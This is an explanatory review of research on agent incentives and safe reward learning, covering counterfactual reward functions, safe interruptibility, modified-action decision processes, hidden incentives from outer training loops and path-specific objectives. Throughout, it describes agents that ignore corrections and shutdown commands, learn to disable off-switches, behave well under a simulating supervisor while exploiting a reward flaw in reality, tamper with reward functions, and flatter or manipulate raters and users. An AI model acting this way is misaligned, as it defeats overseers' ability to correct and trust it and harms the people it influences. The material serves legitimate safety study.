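An incentive to get better information is usually welcome because it leads the agent to learn its task and keep the feedback channel working. But it can also lead to bad behavior, such as Everitt and colleagues' example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. In the table, asking the expert raises the expected reward by 0.625. If none of the reward functions in the agent's prior takes the expert's annoyance into account, the agent will press for an answer whether or not the expert wants to give one.

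The design also depends on a likelihood function, which describes how feedback relates to the intended settings. The agent can't learn this function by itself because it never observes those settings, so designers have to supply it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested assuming that people are approximately rational, so that they choose an action more often the better it serves their goal. This may describe ordinary feedback well enough, but feedback that the agent has tampered with need not follow the same pattern.

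The designers might overlook the fool's habits and tell the agent that everyone independently gives the right answer nine times out of ten. If the agent then hears "diamonds" once from the expert and "rocks" twice from the fool, it will correctly apply this likelihood and become 90% sure that the person wants rocks.

### Corrections that a direct learner ignores

A direct learner has no reason to follow a correction that it considers uninformative. Ignoring the correction helps if the correction is mistaken, but is dangerous if the agent's model is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs a case where a single sign error makes the agent ignore a correction it should follow.

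An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. The human recommends an action, and the agent treats the recommendation as evidence about $\theta$. In one case in ten, however, a programming error has given the agent the formula $2 + 52\theta$. It then calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both values are more than 1, so it chooses the risky action whatever the human reveals about $\theta$.

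With probability 5%, the agent has the wrong formula and $\theta$ is 1, and the human loses 50. This lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human expects to lose overall. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores that too.

Hard-coding the agent to obey the shutdown command helps. The human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent doesn't take it, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But the faulty agent will take a route where the command isn't available if it can. Carey concludes that theorems about deferential agents are no substitute for a working shutdown button, because the button is meant for cases where the theorems' assumptions fail.

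*Human Control* (2023) later gave conditions under which a CIRL agent shuts down when it should. The agent must know everything the human's request is based on and be able to shut itself down, and the human must never request an unnecessary shutdown. These conditions are demanding, and Carey's faulty agent shows how much depends on the agent's model being right.

Everitt and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in the 2019 version of their paper. Designers could let people change the likelihood function, and could apply the TI-ignoring method to it so that the agent has no reason to resist a correction.

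### Asking what feedback would have followed a safe policy

The other uninfluenceable design uses a counterfactual reward function, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago can't influence that function. An agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the message itself. A third agent is told to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still write its own message, but it learns nothing by doing so about what the message would otherwise have been.

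To turn this into a design, the designers choose a fixed policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ that they trust not to manipulate anyone. The probability of each reward function in an environment $\mu$ is then

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi^{\text{safe}}, \mu)\,P(R \mid h).$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain the agent's actual policy. The same construction works for any learning process, however easy the original was to rig.

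Everitt and colleagues draw the design as a twin network, a diagram with two copies of most of its nodes. One copy represents what actually happens. The other represents what would have happened if $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ had chosen the actions. Both copies share the starting state and the user's intentions, so events in the actual world can be evidence about the hypothetical one. Each reward has one arrow from the actual state $S_t$ and another from the hypothetical reward settings $\tilde\Theta_t$. The agent's actions have no path to $\tilde\Theta_t$, so it can affect the reward only by changing the actual state. (The frameworks paper draws the counterfactual oracle in the same way, with a hypothetical world where nobody reads the answer.)

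In the gridworld with the expert and the fool, suppose $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ stays in the left half of the map, where the expert is. The agent may know from exploring that the fool would approve of everything, but it still scores all its plans by what the expert would have said, because it knows that an agent following $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ would have met only the expert. Claim 5 states that, under the three assumptions from current-reward-function optimisation, the only instrumental goal such an agent can have for the implemented reward function is to make it more informative about its hypothetical counterpart.

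Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on a gridworld version of the career example. The agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and every step costs 0.1. The father is one square from the start and the mother two squares away on the other side. The safe policy walks to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. An agent that hasn't asked anyone gives each career equal weight. Both agents learned their policies by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, with the following results:

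| What the agent knows about the parents | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is an independent coin toss | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
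| They agree, but the answer is unknown | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say but has to hear it before the banker function takes full effect, while the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. In the second row, the standard agent avoids asking because either answer would leave it with the less rewarding function. The two agents behave alike only in the last row, where the original process is already uninfluenceable. The test is tiny, and the mother's authority comes entirely from the researchers' choice of safe policy, since a safe policy that walked to the father would have made his answer the correct one.

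This design avoids some of the difficulty with the likelihood function. The agent has to predict how the user would respond to $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. It can learn to do this from experience if people respond the same way in the actual and hypothetical worlds. A naive reward model can then take the predicted feedback at face value, since nobody has tampered with it. Both designs can require a lot of computation.

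However, a counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Suppose the reward function initially rewards both rocks and diamonds, and under the safe policy the agent carries only diamonds. The real agent fills the goal area with rocks, and the user objects. Under the safe policy, the user would never have seen the rocks and so would not have objected. The reward function learned from this hypothetical feedback therefore still rewards rocks, and the agent keeps delivering them. Online feedback is most useful for such corrections, which respond to something the agent has only just discovered.

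The problem doesn't arise in the 2021 gridworld, because the safe policy there is for the agent to go to the user and stay, and the user sets both rewards correctly without having to see a mistake first. In a harder task, the designers would need a safe policy that brings out all the corrections they will later want. Armstrong and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so an uninfluenceable one needs careful specification in advance.

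Unlike a TI-ignoring agent, an agent of either design can plan for learning more about what people want, so it has a reason to avoid steps that are hard to reverse, such as starting the unstoppable diamond-making process.

### When the person's wishes can change

In the diagram for direct learning, no arrow leads into $\Theta_*$, so nothing the agent does can change what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. In their example, a recommender system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but once converted, he rates each further one at 100. A system that scores each step by Bob's wishes at the time will accept the initial loss and convert him if it has more than two steps. Bob's feedback is sincere throughout, but the system gets a higher score by changing what he wants.

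Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such cases, including scoring everything by the person's initial wishes. Each either risks influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that in many settings the best action is to do nothing. They also observe that telling a different story about the same mathematics can make the same influence seem desirable, so the formal model may not be enough to determine which of Bob's wishes the system should serve.

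## Which diagram a learning algorithm optimises, 2016–2021

The designs for safe reward learning start from an objective and assume that the agent optimises it. In practice, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy step by step with an update rule, which can leave out some effects of the agent's actions. Two algorithms can therefore learn different behaviour from the same environment and rewards. Researchers first worked this out for interruptions, where a person overrides an agent that is still learning.

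### Interrupting an agent while it learns

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry in boxes from outside. Carrying is more important, so it earns a higher reward. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors. The robot gets no reward for those trips, so it may learn to stay inside and sort, even though its owners didn't intend the interruptions to count against carrying.

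Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. With some probability, the agent follows an imposed policy, such as stopping all movement, instead of its own. They call an agent safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the policy that would be best without further interruptions. The probability of interruption may rise almost to certainty over time, but it must rise slowly enough for the agent to keep exploring.

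Whether an algorithm meets this definition depends on how it estimates the value of what comes next. Q-learning and a similar method called SARSA both keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step they move the estimate a little way towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{SARSA: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

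Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Q-learning uses the best available next action, even if the agent takes a different one. This makes it an *off-policy* method, which can learn about one policy while following another. SARSA is *on-policy*, because it uses the action the agent takes next. If a person forces the agent to take a low-value action, SARSA lowers its estimate for the step before.

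Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as it keeps trying every action in every state, and that SARSA isn't. Their counterexample has two states and $\gamma = 0.5$. One plan stays in a state where nobody interrupts and earns 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 1.8. The other earns 1 at every step if it isn't interrupted, for a total of 2, but it passes through a state where an interruption forces a move that earns nothing. If interruptions succeed there at least half the time, the second plan is worth at most 1.75, so SARSA learns to avoid that state.

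A small change makes SARSA safely interruptible. The algorithm computes its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when a person has forced a different one. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. They leave open whether the same is possible for algorithms that search directly for a good policy. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the question to several agents learning at once.

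### An off-switch with two states

An example with invented numbers shows how an update rule can determine whether an agent disables its off-switch. At each step the agent can work for a reward of 1, wait for 0, or disable the switch for 0. While the switch works, a supervisor makes the agent wait half the time, whatever action it chose. Once the agent disables the switch, nobody can interrupt it. The discount factor is 0.9, so uninterrupted work is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

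Q-learning computes its estimates as if the agent will take the best action at the next step. It therefore values working at $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, the same value it would have without a supervisor. Disabling the switch wastes a step and is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the agent leaves the switch alone. SARSA uses the executed action, so its estimates also include the steps on which the agent will have to wait. If the agent always tried to work, SARSA would value working at 5.5 and disabling at 9. The agent therefore starts disabling the switch, and the estimates settle at the values in the second row.

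| Learning rule, with the switch working | Value of working | Value of disabling | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 9 | Work |
| SARSA, using the executed next action | 8.4 | 9 | Disable |
| Q-learning, recording the intended action | 7.9 | 8.2 | Disable |
| Search over whole policies | 5 | 8.2 | Disable |

In the third row, when the supervisor makes the agent wait, the program instead records that the agent worked and received no reward. Q-learning then treats the interruption as an unlucky result of working, which the agent can avoid by disabling the switch. In the last row, the algorithm compares the total reward that each policy earns from the start, including interruptions.

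Researchers at DeepMind came across this bookkeeping problem in 2017, when they built an off-switch gridworld. The agent walks through a corridor to a goal, and in one cell it has a 50% chance of getting stuck for the rest of the episode unless it has made a detour over a button. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, did not, but this result depended on changing the program so that Rainbow learned from the executed move instead of the proposed one.

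They also turned off Rainbow's multi-step returns, a standard feature that adds up several actual rewards before estimating the rest. Multi-step returns make the algorithm partly on-policy, because those rewards depend on the agent's actual next moves, including forced ones. In the two-state example, Q-learning with three-step returns would value a policy of always working at about 6.8 and disabling the switch at 9, so it would learn to disable the switch.

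### Decision processes with modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise interruptions to any gap between what a policy specifies and what the agent does. Their modified-action Markov decision process is an ordinary decision process with one extra part, a rule

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

which gives the probability that the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary process this is simply $\pi(a \mid s)$. The rule can depend on the whole policy, not just on the action it specifies in the current state. It can therefore represent a supervisor who inspects a neural network and lets it act only if the inspection is satisfactory, as well as a safety constraint or a damaged motor.

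They call $\pi$ the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy. This gives SARSA two versions, which are identical when nobody modifies the actions:

| Algorithm | Next action $a'$ in the target $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$ | Modifications it takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The action with the highest $Q(s',a')$ | None |
| Virtual SARSA | Drawn from $\pi(\cdot \mid s')$ | None |
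| Empirical SARSA | Drawn from $P_A(\cdot \mid \pi, s')$ | Those at later steps |
| Whole-policy search | No such target; it maximises $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t \mid \pi\right]$ | All |

The proof for Q-learning takes one line. The equation that its final estimates must satisfy doesn't contain $P_A$, so the equation and its solution are the same as for the environment without modifications. Virtual SARSA reaches that solution too. DeepMind's researchers had used the distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning to explain their results. Langlois and Everitt conclude that this distinction doesn't predict how an algorithm responds to modifications, since Virtual SARSA is on-policy and still ignores them.

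Langlois and Everitt also prove that the algorithms reach these solutions. With a table of estimates and suitably shrinking learning rates, Q-learning converges if the agent keeps executing every action in every state. For Virtual SARSA to converge, its policy must also settle on the actions with the highest estimates. The exploration condition is harder to meet than usual because a supervisor who always blocks an action prevents the agent from learning its value.

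Empirical SARSA converges under the same conditions if its equations have a solution, but they may have none. In one counterexample with $\gamma = 0.9$, action 1 earns 2 and ends the episode, action 2 earns −2 and ends it, and action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again. The environment replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy always chooses action 3. As long as the policy sometimes chooses action 1, action 3 has the higher value. Once the policy always chooses action 3, that action is worth $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$ and action 1 is better again, so no policy is best by its own estimates.

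### One environment, three diagrams

To represent these differences, Langlois and Everitt draw a diagram of what the algorithm optimises, which can differ from the process that generates its data. The decision node is the whole policy $\Pi$, because the agent doesn't fully control its individual actions. The modification rule $P_A$ is a chance node with an information link into $\Pi$, since training can adapt the policy to the rule even if the agent never observes it directly. (*Discovering Agents* (2022) later redrew the problem with separate nodes for the mechanisms behind each variable.)

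For whole-policy search, $P_A$ has arrows into every action, which allows two incentives. The agent may steer towards states where modifications matter less, for instance by disabling an off-switch, or it may shape its policy to avoid triggering them, for instance by appearing harmless to an inspector. For Q-learning and virtual SARSA, the arrows from $P_A$ to the actions disappear, and so do both incentives. Empirical SARSA keeps the arrows into later actions but not the one into the current action, so it can learn to disable the switch but has no incentive to disguise its policy.

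The supervisor may have influence even where the diagram has no arrow. Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that Q-learning effectively assumes nobody will modify the next action. The agent loses reward whenever this assumption is false, but it doesn't learn to prevent the loss.

### A supervisor that simulates the agent

Langlois and Everitt tested all four approaches in an environment where the agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy and aborts the real task if the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, which gives the agent a reward of −3.

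Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. For whole-policy search, the researchers used an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a policy and keeps moving towards those that score well. The rewards below follow from the rules of the environment. The last two columns give results from versions of two DeepMind gridworlds. One is the off-switch gridworld. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random.

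| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward | Disables off-switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

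An honest agent that chose reality and completed the task everywhere would have an expected reward of 1.8. Q-learning and virtual SARSA do far worse, because the supervisor catches them every time they enter reality and they never adapt. Empirical SARSA predicts that the task will be aborted, so it chooses the simulation. The evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more training data, but it finds the policy with the highest reward. That policy behaves well in simulation and exploits the flaw when it is in reality.

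Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be the best ones here, since their failures make the flaw in the reward function obvious. But these agents also drink the whisky, because they ignore its effect on their moves and value the route to the goal as if they could still walk it reliably. Designers can sometimes get both behaviours right by choosing what the program records. If it records the intended move after the agent drinks, Q-learning treats the random moves as a consequence of drinking and avoids the whisky. This doesn't work when the modification depends on what the policy would do in other states, as it does in the simulation check.

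These results closely match the theory, but the environments are tiny and the first three algorithms store a separate value for every state and action. Even so, some virtual SARSA runs fluctuated between strategies in the off-switch gridworld, probably because the researchers used a fixed learning rate there. The theory also leaves out REINFORCE, which raises the probability of actions that led to high reward. REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient method, and developers commonly train language models with methods from this family.

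In another experiment, the agent has three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, and the environment favours whichever actions the policy makes unlikely. The evolution strategy gave the worst action the highest probability and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both versions of SARSA always chose the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE chose the two better actions about equally often and earned −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

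An agent's behaviour in an off-switch gridworld doesn't by itself show which diagram its training optimised. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of DeepMind's gridworlds to language models without training them on the task. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well on safe interruptibility, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. When the tile stopped it, the model concluded that it had picked the object up.

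### A short-sighted learner inside an outer loop

An algorithm can also ignore an effect that falls beyond its horizon. With a discount factor of 0, an agent maximises only its immediate reward, so it should have no incentive to increase later rewards. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that this protection can fail when another algorithm tunes or selects the agent.

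Krueger and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that change their own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by understanding its users better, or by driving away users who are hard to predict. They say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not learn the behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Changing the learning algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive even when the environment and the performance measure stay the same.

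They designed a "unit test" to detect this, based on the prisoner's dilemma. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did at the previous step, which it can't observe:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more right away but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. In this test, the designers want a short-sighted agent, so an agent passes by defecting. REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0 almost always passed.

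Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, at fixed intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. It also varies settings such as the learning rate. The learners still maximised only their immediate reward, but they were ranked by their reward on the last step of each interval. With large populations and short intervals, they often learned to cooperate. A learner that tends to cooperate is more likely to have cooperated on the previous step, which raises its reward on the step used for ranking.

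A supervised learning version of the test gave similar results. A program predicts two random numbers that each average 0, so its best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes exactly 0 at the next step, which makes it easy to predict. Programs trained in the ordinary way didn't learn to use this effect, but those trained with population-based training often did.

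In control experiments, REINFORCE replaced population-based training as the outer loop and maximised the total reward over an interval. Cooperation then appeared only if the interval was longer than one step, because a longer interval gave the outer loop a longer horizon. Population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between a learner's present policy and its previous action.

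That correlation can produce far-sighted behaviour despite a short horizon, even without an outer loop. Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. Whenever defecting looked better, the agent defected several times in a row, and the repeated rewards of −0.5 lowered its estimate of defecting's value again. To get this result, the researchers had to arrange the starting conditions, which included giving the agent one artificial memory of a bad reward for defecting. With ordinary starting conditions, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it doesn't show that such failures are common.

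The proposed remedy is context swapping, in which the learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that cooperates leaves the benefit to the next one. This reduced cooperation in the unit tests almost to the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and one-step intervals.

Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The copies of the environment became different as their users changed, so a learner that moved between them faced different tasks. Population-based training improved accuracy faster in this simulation, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among recommenders with over 60% accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The simulation assumed that recommendations change users,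 and it measured only how much the training method amplified that change.

### From interruptions to tampering

Q-learning is unaffected by forced actions, but reward tampering does affect it, because it learns from whatever reward $r$ the implemented function returns. If the agent rewrites that function to return higher rewards, those rewards enter the update target directly. The diagram for ordinary Q-learning therefore keeps the path from the agent's actions through the reward settings to the reward, as does the diagram for whole-policy search.

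Current-reward-function optimisation removes the path. To apply it, a learner could keep a separate table $Q_\theta$ for each possible setting $\theta$ of the reward function, with the target

$$R(s';\theta) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\theta(s',a'),$$

and act on the table for the setting now in force. The maximum makes this learner TI-ignoring, since it assumes that later actions will still serve $\theta$. A target that used the action the agent really takes would make it TI-considering. Everitt and colleagues accordingly suggest that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some versions of SARSA naturally TI-considering.

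An agent's horizon determines how many later rewards the diagram links to an action. Suppose that altering the reward function reduces an agent's current reward by 1 and raises every later reward by 0.5. The change increases the agent's discounted return if $0.5\gamma/(1-\gamma) > 1$, so the discount factor must be above two thirds. An agent with a discount factor of 0 would not make the change for the sake of its immediate reward. But the discount factor alone doesn't determine the incentive, because multi-step returns can credit an action with rewards from later steps, and an agent that can't observe its earlier actions may credit their effects to its present action. An analyst therefore needs to know which rewards the program attributes to each action, and whether it records the intended action or the executed one.

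An outer loop needs its own diagram, with the choice of learner as the decision and the selection score as the utility. In the same example, population-based training with ten-step intervals would compare learners by their reward on the tenth step. A learner that altered its reward function early in the interval would score 0.5 higher than one that had not, and the outer loop would tend to copy it. The same problem can arise in short-sighted training of language models, because a developer who trains several models and keeps the one with the highest reward is also running an outer loop, though with far fewer rounds of selection. Scoring the candidates with a reward function that none of them could alter would prevent tampering from raising their scores.

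## Objectives that leave out one effect of an action, 2022

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) take the idea of scoring an agent with a reward function it can't alter and extend it to any variable that the agent should not use as a means to its reward. The agent acts in an unchanged environment, where manipulating a person's opinions may well increase the usual reward. But training scores each action as if those opinions had followed their natural course.

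### Delicate variables

Farquhar and colleagues call a variable delicate if designers find it hard to write a reward for it, and an agent could easily do harm by influencing it on purpose. A user's political beliefs are an example. There may be no acceptable ranking of beliefs for a recommender system to promote, and even designers who have a ranking in mind may not trust themselves to write it down correctly.

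In other cases the law forbids rewarding an effect. A trading program rewarded for moving a share price may be committing market manipulation. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law without weighing the political consequences. Reward tampering is another effect to leave out of the objective, because a penalty for it may not work once the agent has replaced the function that imposes it.

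An agent can still have an incentive to influence the delicate variable when the reward formula leaves it out, because the variable can affect things that are in the formula. For example, a recommender rewarded for clicks has an incentive to change its users' opinions if some opinions lead to more clicks.

### Direct and indirect effects

An example with invented numbers shows what the method changes. An assistant answers a question, and a rater scores the answer for quality, adding 5 points if the rater is in a good mood. The assistant can give a plain answer, a flattering one, or a careful one that points out a mistake in the rater's question.

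| Answer | Quality | Chance of a good mood | Expected rating | Expected rating with the mood as under the plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 7 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Plain | 6 | 0.4 | 8 | 8 |
| Flattering | 4 | 0.9 | 8.5 | 6 |

An assistant that maximises its expected rating flatters the rater. Let $a$ be its answer, $\bar a$ a default answer (here the plain one), $M$ the mood and $U$ the rating. As in the test for an instrumental control incentive, $M_{\bar a}$ is the mood the rater would have been in after the default answer. The *direct effect* of $a$ is the change in rating when the answer changes but the mood stays as it would have been:

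$$\mathbb{E}[U_{a,\,M_{\bar a}}] - \mathbb{E}[U_{\bar a}].$$

The *indirect effect* is the change when the answer stays at the default but the mood becomes what $a$ would have made it:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{\bar a,\,M_a}] - \mathbb{E}[U_{\bar a}].$$

For the flattering answer, the direct effect is $6 - 8 = -2$ and the indirect effect is $10.5 - 8 = 2.5$. Together they make up the 0.5 points by which flattery beats the plain answer. (The two effects add up this neatly only because the mood adds the same bonus to every answer.)

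A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action along chosen causal paths. Here it keeps only the direct effect, so the assistant maximises $\mathbb{E}[U_{a,\,M_{\bar a}}]$, shown in the last column of the table, and the careful answer now scores highest.

Everitt and colleagues explain control incentives by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One affects the world only through the variable in question, and the other affects it in every other way. In those terms, a path-specific objective fixes the first copy at the default and lets the agent choose only the second.

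Farquhar and colleagues describe the result as an agent that doesn't intend to affect the delicate variable. They take this notion of intent from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also discusses it. An agent intends to influence a variable when it would be willing to switch to another policy if the influence were guaranteed to happen anyway. By this definition, the flattering assistant intends to influence the rater's mood. If the rater were going to be just as cheerful without the flattery, the careful answer would earn 11.5 and the assistant would give that instead.

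### The training procedure

In a longer task, Farquhar and colleagues split the state at each step into a delicate part $Z_t$ and an ordinary part $S_t$. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The designers draw the causal graph, deciding which variables are delicate and which arrows connect them to the rest.
2. They choose a default way of acting that they trust.
3. For the state the agent is in, they estimate how the delicate variables would develop under that default. The estimate must not depend on anything the agent's action affects.
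4. For each candidate action, a simulation predicts the return with the delicate variables held to those estimates. It fills in later actions with the policy the agent currently expects to follow.
5. The learning algorithm favours the actions with the highest predicted return.

Unlike the diagram of this agent's real environment, the diagram of what it optimises has no arrows into the later delicate variables from its actions or from the ordinary state they influence. By the path test, the agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive on those variables.

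Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to carry out step 3. The most principled is to simulate the whole system under a trusted policy, which requires a good simulator. An easier way is to write a rule for how the delicate variable usually changes. The simplest is to freeze the variable at its current value, which is reasonable if it would have changed little. Several earlier designs fit this scheme. Current-reward-function optimisation freezes the reward settings, and counterfactual reward functions use a trusted policy.

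The choice of default can matter a lot. Suppose a cheerful rater gives every answer a 9. If the default is the plain answer, the careful answer scores 0.6 points higher than the plain one. That lead shrinks to 0.1 if the default is flattery, because the imagined rater is then nearly always cheerful, and the assistant has little reason to improve its answers.

### What an experiment can't reveal

For a single step, the designers can measure everything they need. They find out how often the default answer leads to each mood, and how each answer scores in each mood, and combine the two:

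$$\mathbb{E}[U_{a,\,M_{\bar a}}] = \sum_m P(M = m \mid do(\bar a))\;\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(a, M = m)].$$

For the careful answer this gives $0.4 \times 12 + 0.6 \times 7 = 9$.

Over several steps, measurement is generally not enough. Suppose the answer affects how long the rater spends reading, which affects both the rating and the rater's later mood. Calculating the objective requires both the reading time that the actual answer produces, for its effect on the rating, and the reading time that the default answer would have produced, for its effect on the mood. No experiment can observe both for the same rater on the same occasion.

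A simulator can compute how a rater would have responded without the agent's influence, because it can run the same rater twice with the same random numbers. Without a simulator, designers have to add assumptions or accept an approximation. If the agent's actions can't affect the approximated value, even an inaccurate approximation removes the control incentive, but it may teach the agent to do the task badly.

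### An ice cream and a news feed

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a small environment where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but only once the person blocking it is gone, and the agent can push that person into the river. The person's position is the delicate variable.

An ordinary agent barges and gets a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective that treats the person's position as fixed takes the long way, because the short way earns nothing while the person is standing there. The researchers also scored both agents with a reward not used in training, which subtracts 11 for barging. On that measure, the ordinary agent gets −1 and the path-specific agent gets 1.

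They then made the path-specific agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes barged by accident. Once the person was in the river, the agent took the short way. It averaged 1.43 on the ordinary reward and 0.9 on the corrected one. Farquhar and colleagues regard this adaptation as often desirable, since the agent responds to changes in the delicate variable without seeking them. But such an agent would have no reason to pull the person out, even if it were rewarded for doing so, because the objective ignores the agent's effect on the person's position.

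The second test used the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, in which population-based training had sped up changes in users' interests. Farquhar and colleagues treated those interests as delicate and users' loyalty to the service as ordinary. When ranking the recommenders, they replaced users' actual interests with an estimate of what they would have been. Across 100 runs, all three ways of making the estimate slowed the drift in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and none added more than 15% to the training time. Simulating a trusted policy (here, random recommendations) worked slightly better than the other two.

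Users' interests still drifted. In this simulation, users become more interested in whatever they see, so even a completely random recommender changes their interests somewhat. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it keeps showing users the same topics.

### Indifference is not protection

The method therefore makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that actions with some other purpose are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that the code of a reward function and people's political preferences may be fairly stable. Proving stability is an open problem, although one harmful example is enough to show that a system is unstable.

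The rater's mood in the earlier example is not stable. The careful answer lowers the chance of a good mood from 0.4 to 0.1, and the assistant gives it anyway because its objective ignores the difference. The damage can also be systematic. The articles that interest a user most may be the ones that radicalise them, and a recommender whose only objective is to interest the user would then also radicalise them. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, had raised this type of problem, where a variable carries information about the agent's utility and the agent influences it systematically without an incentive to do so.

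Carey and colleagues later expanded their 2020 paper on incentives under a new title, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, and added a concept for such cases. The expanded text forms a chapter of Carey's 2024 thesis. There is an *impact incentive* on a variable $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ moves it far enough from where a baseline policy $\pi'$ would have left it:

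$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(W^{\pi}, W^{\pi'})\big] > c,$$

where $\delta$ measures distance and $c$ is a threshold. A single-decision diagram admits an impact incentive if and only if directed paths lead from the decision to $W$ and from the decision to some utility node. The two paths don't have to coincide, so the test also picks out side effects. The path to utility is needed because, without it, every policy is optimal, including the baseline.

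In the rater example, let the distance be 1 if the mood differs from what it would have been after the plain answer, and 0 otherwise. If the same random influences act on the rater after either answer, the careful answer changes the mood 30% of the time. So the path-specific assistant has an impact incentive on the mood for any threshold below 0.3, but no instrumental control incentive on it.

Designers can take the ordinary rating and subtract a penalty for this distance. With a penalty weight of 2, the careful answer scores 6.9, the plain answer 8 and the flattering answer 7.5, so the assistant gives the plain answer. The penalty protects the mood but makes the assistant pass over a better answer. It also restores the control incentive, because the assistant now gains by keeping the mood close to the baseline.

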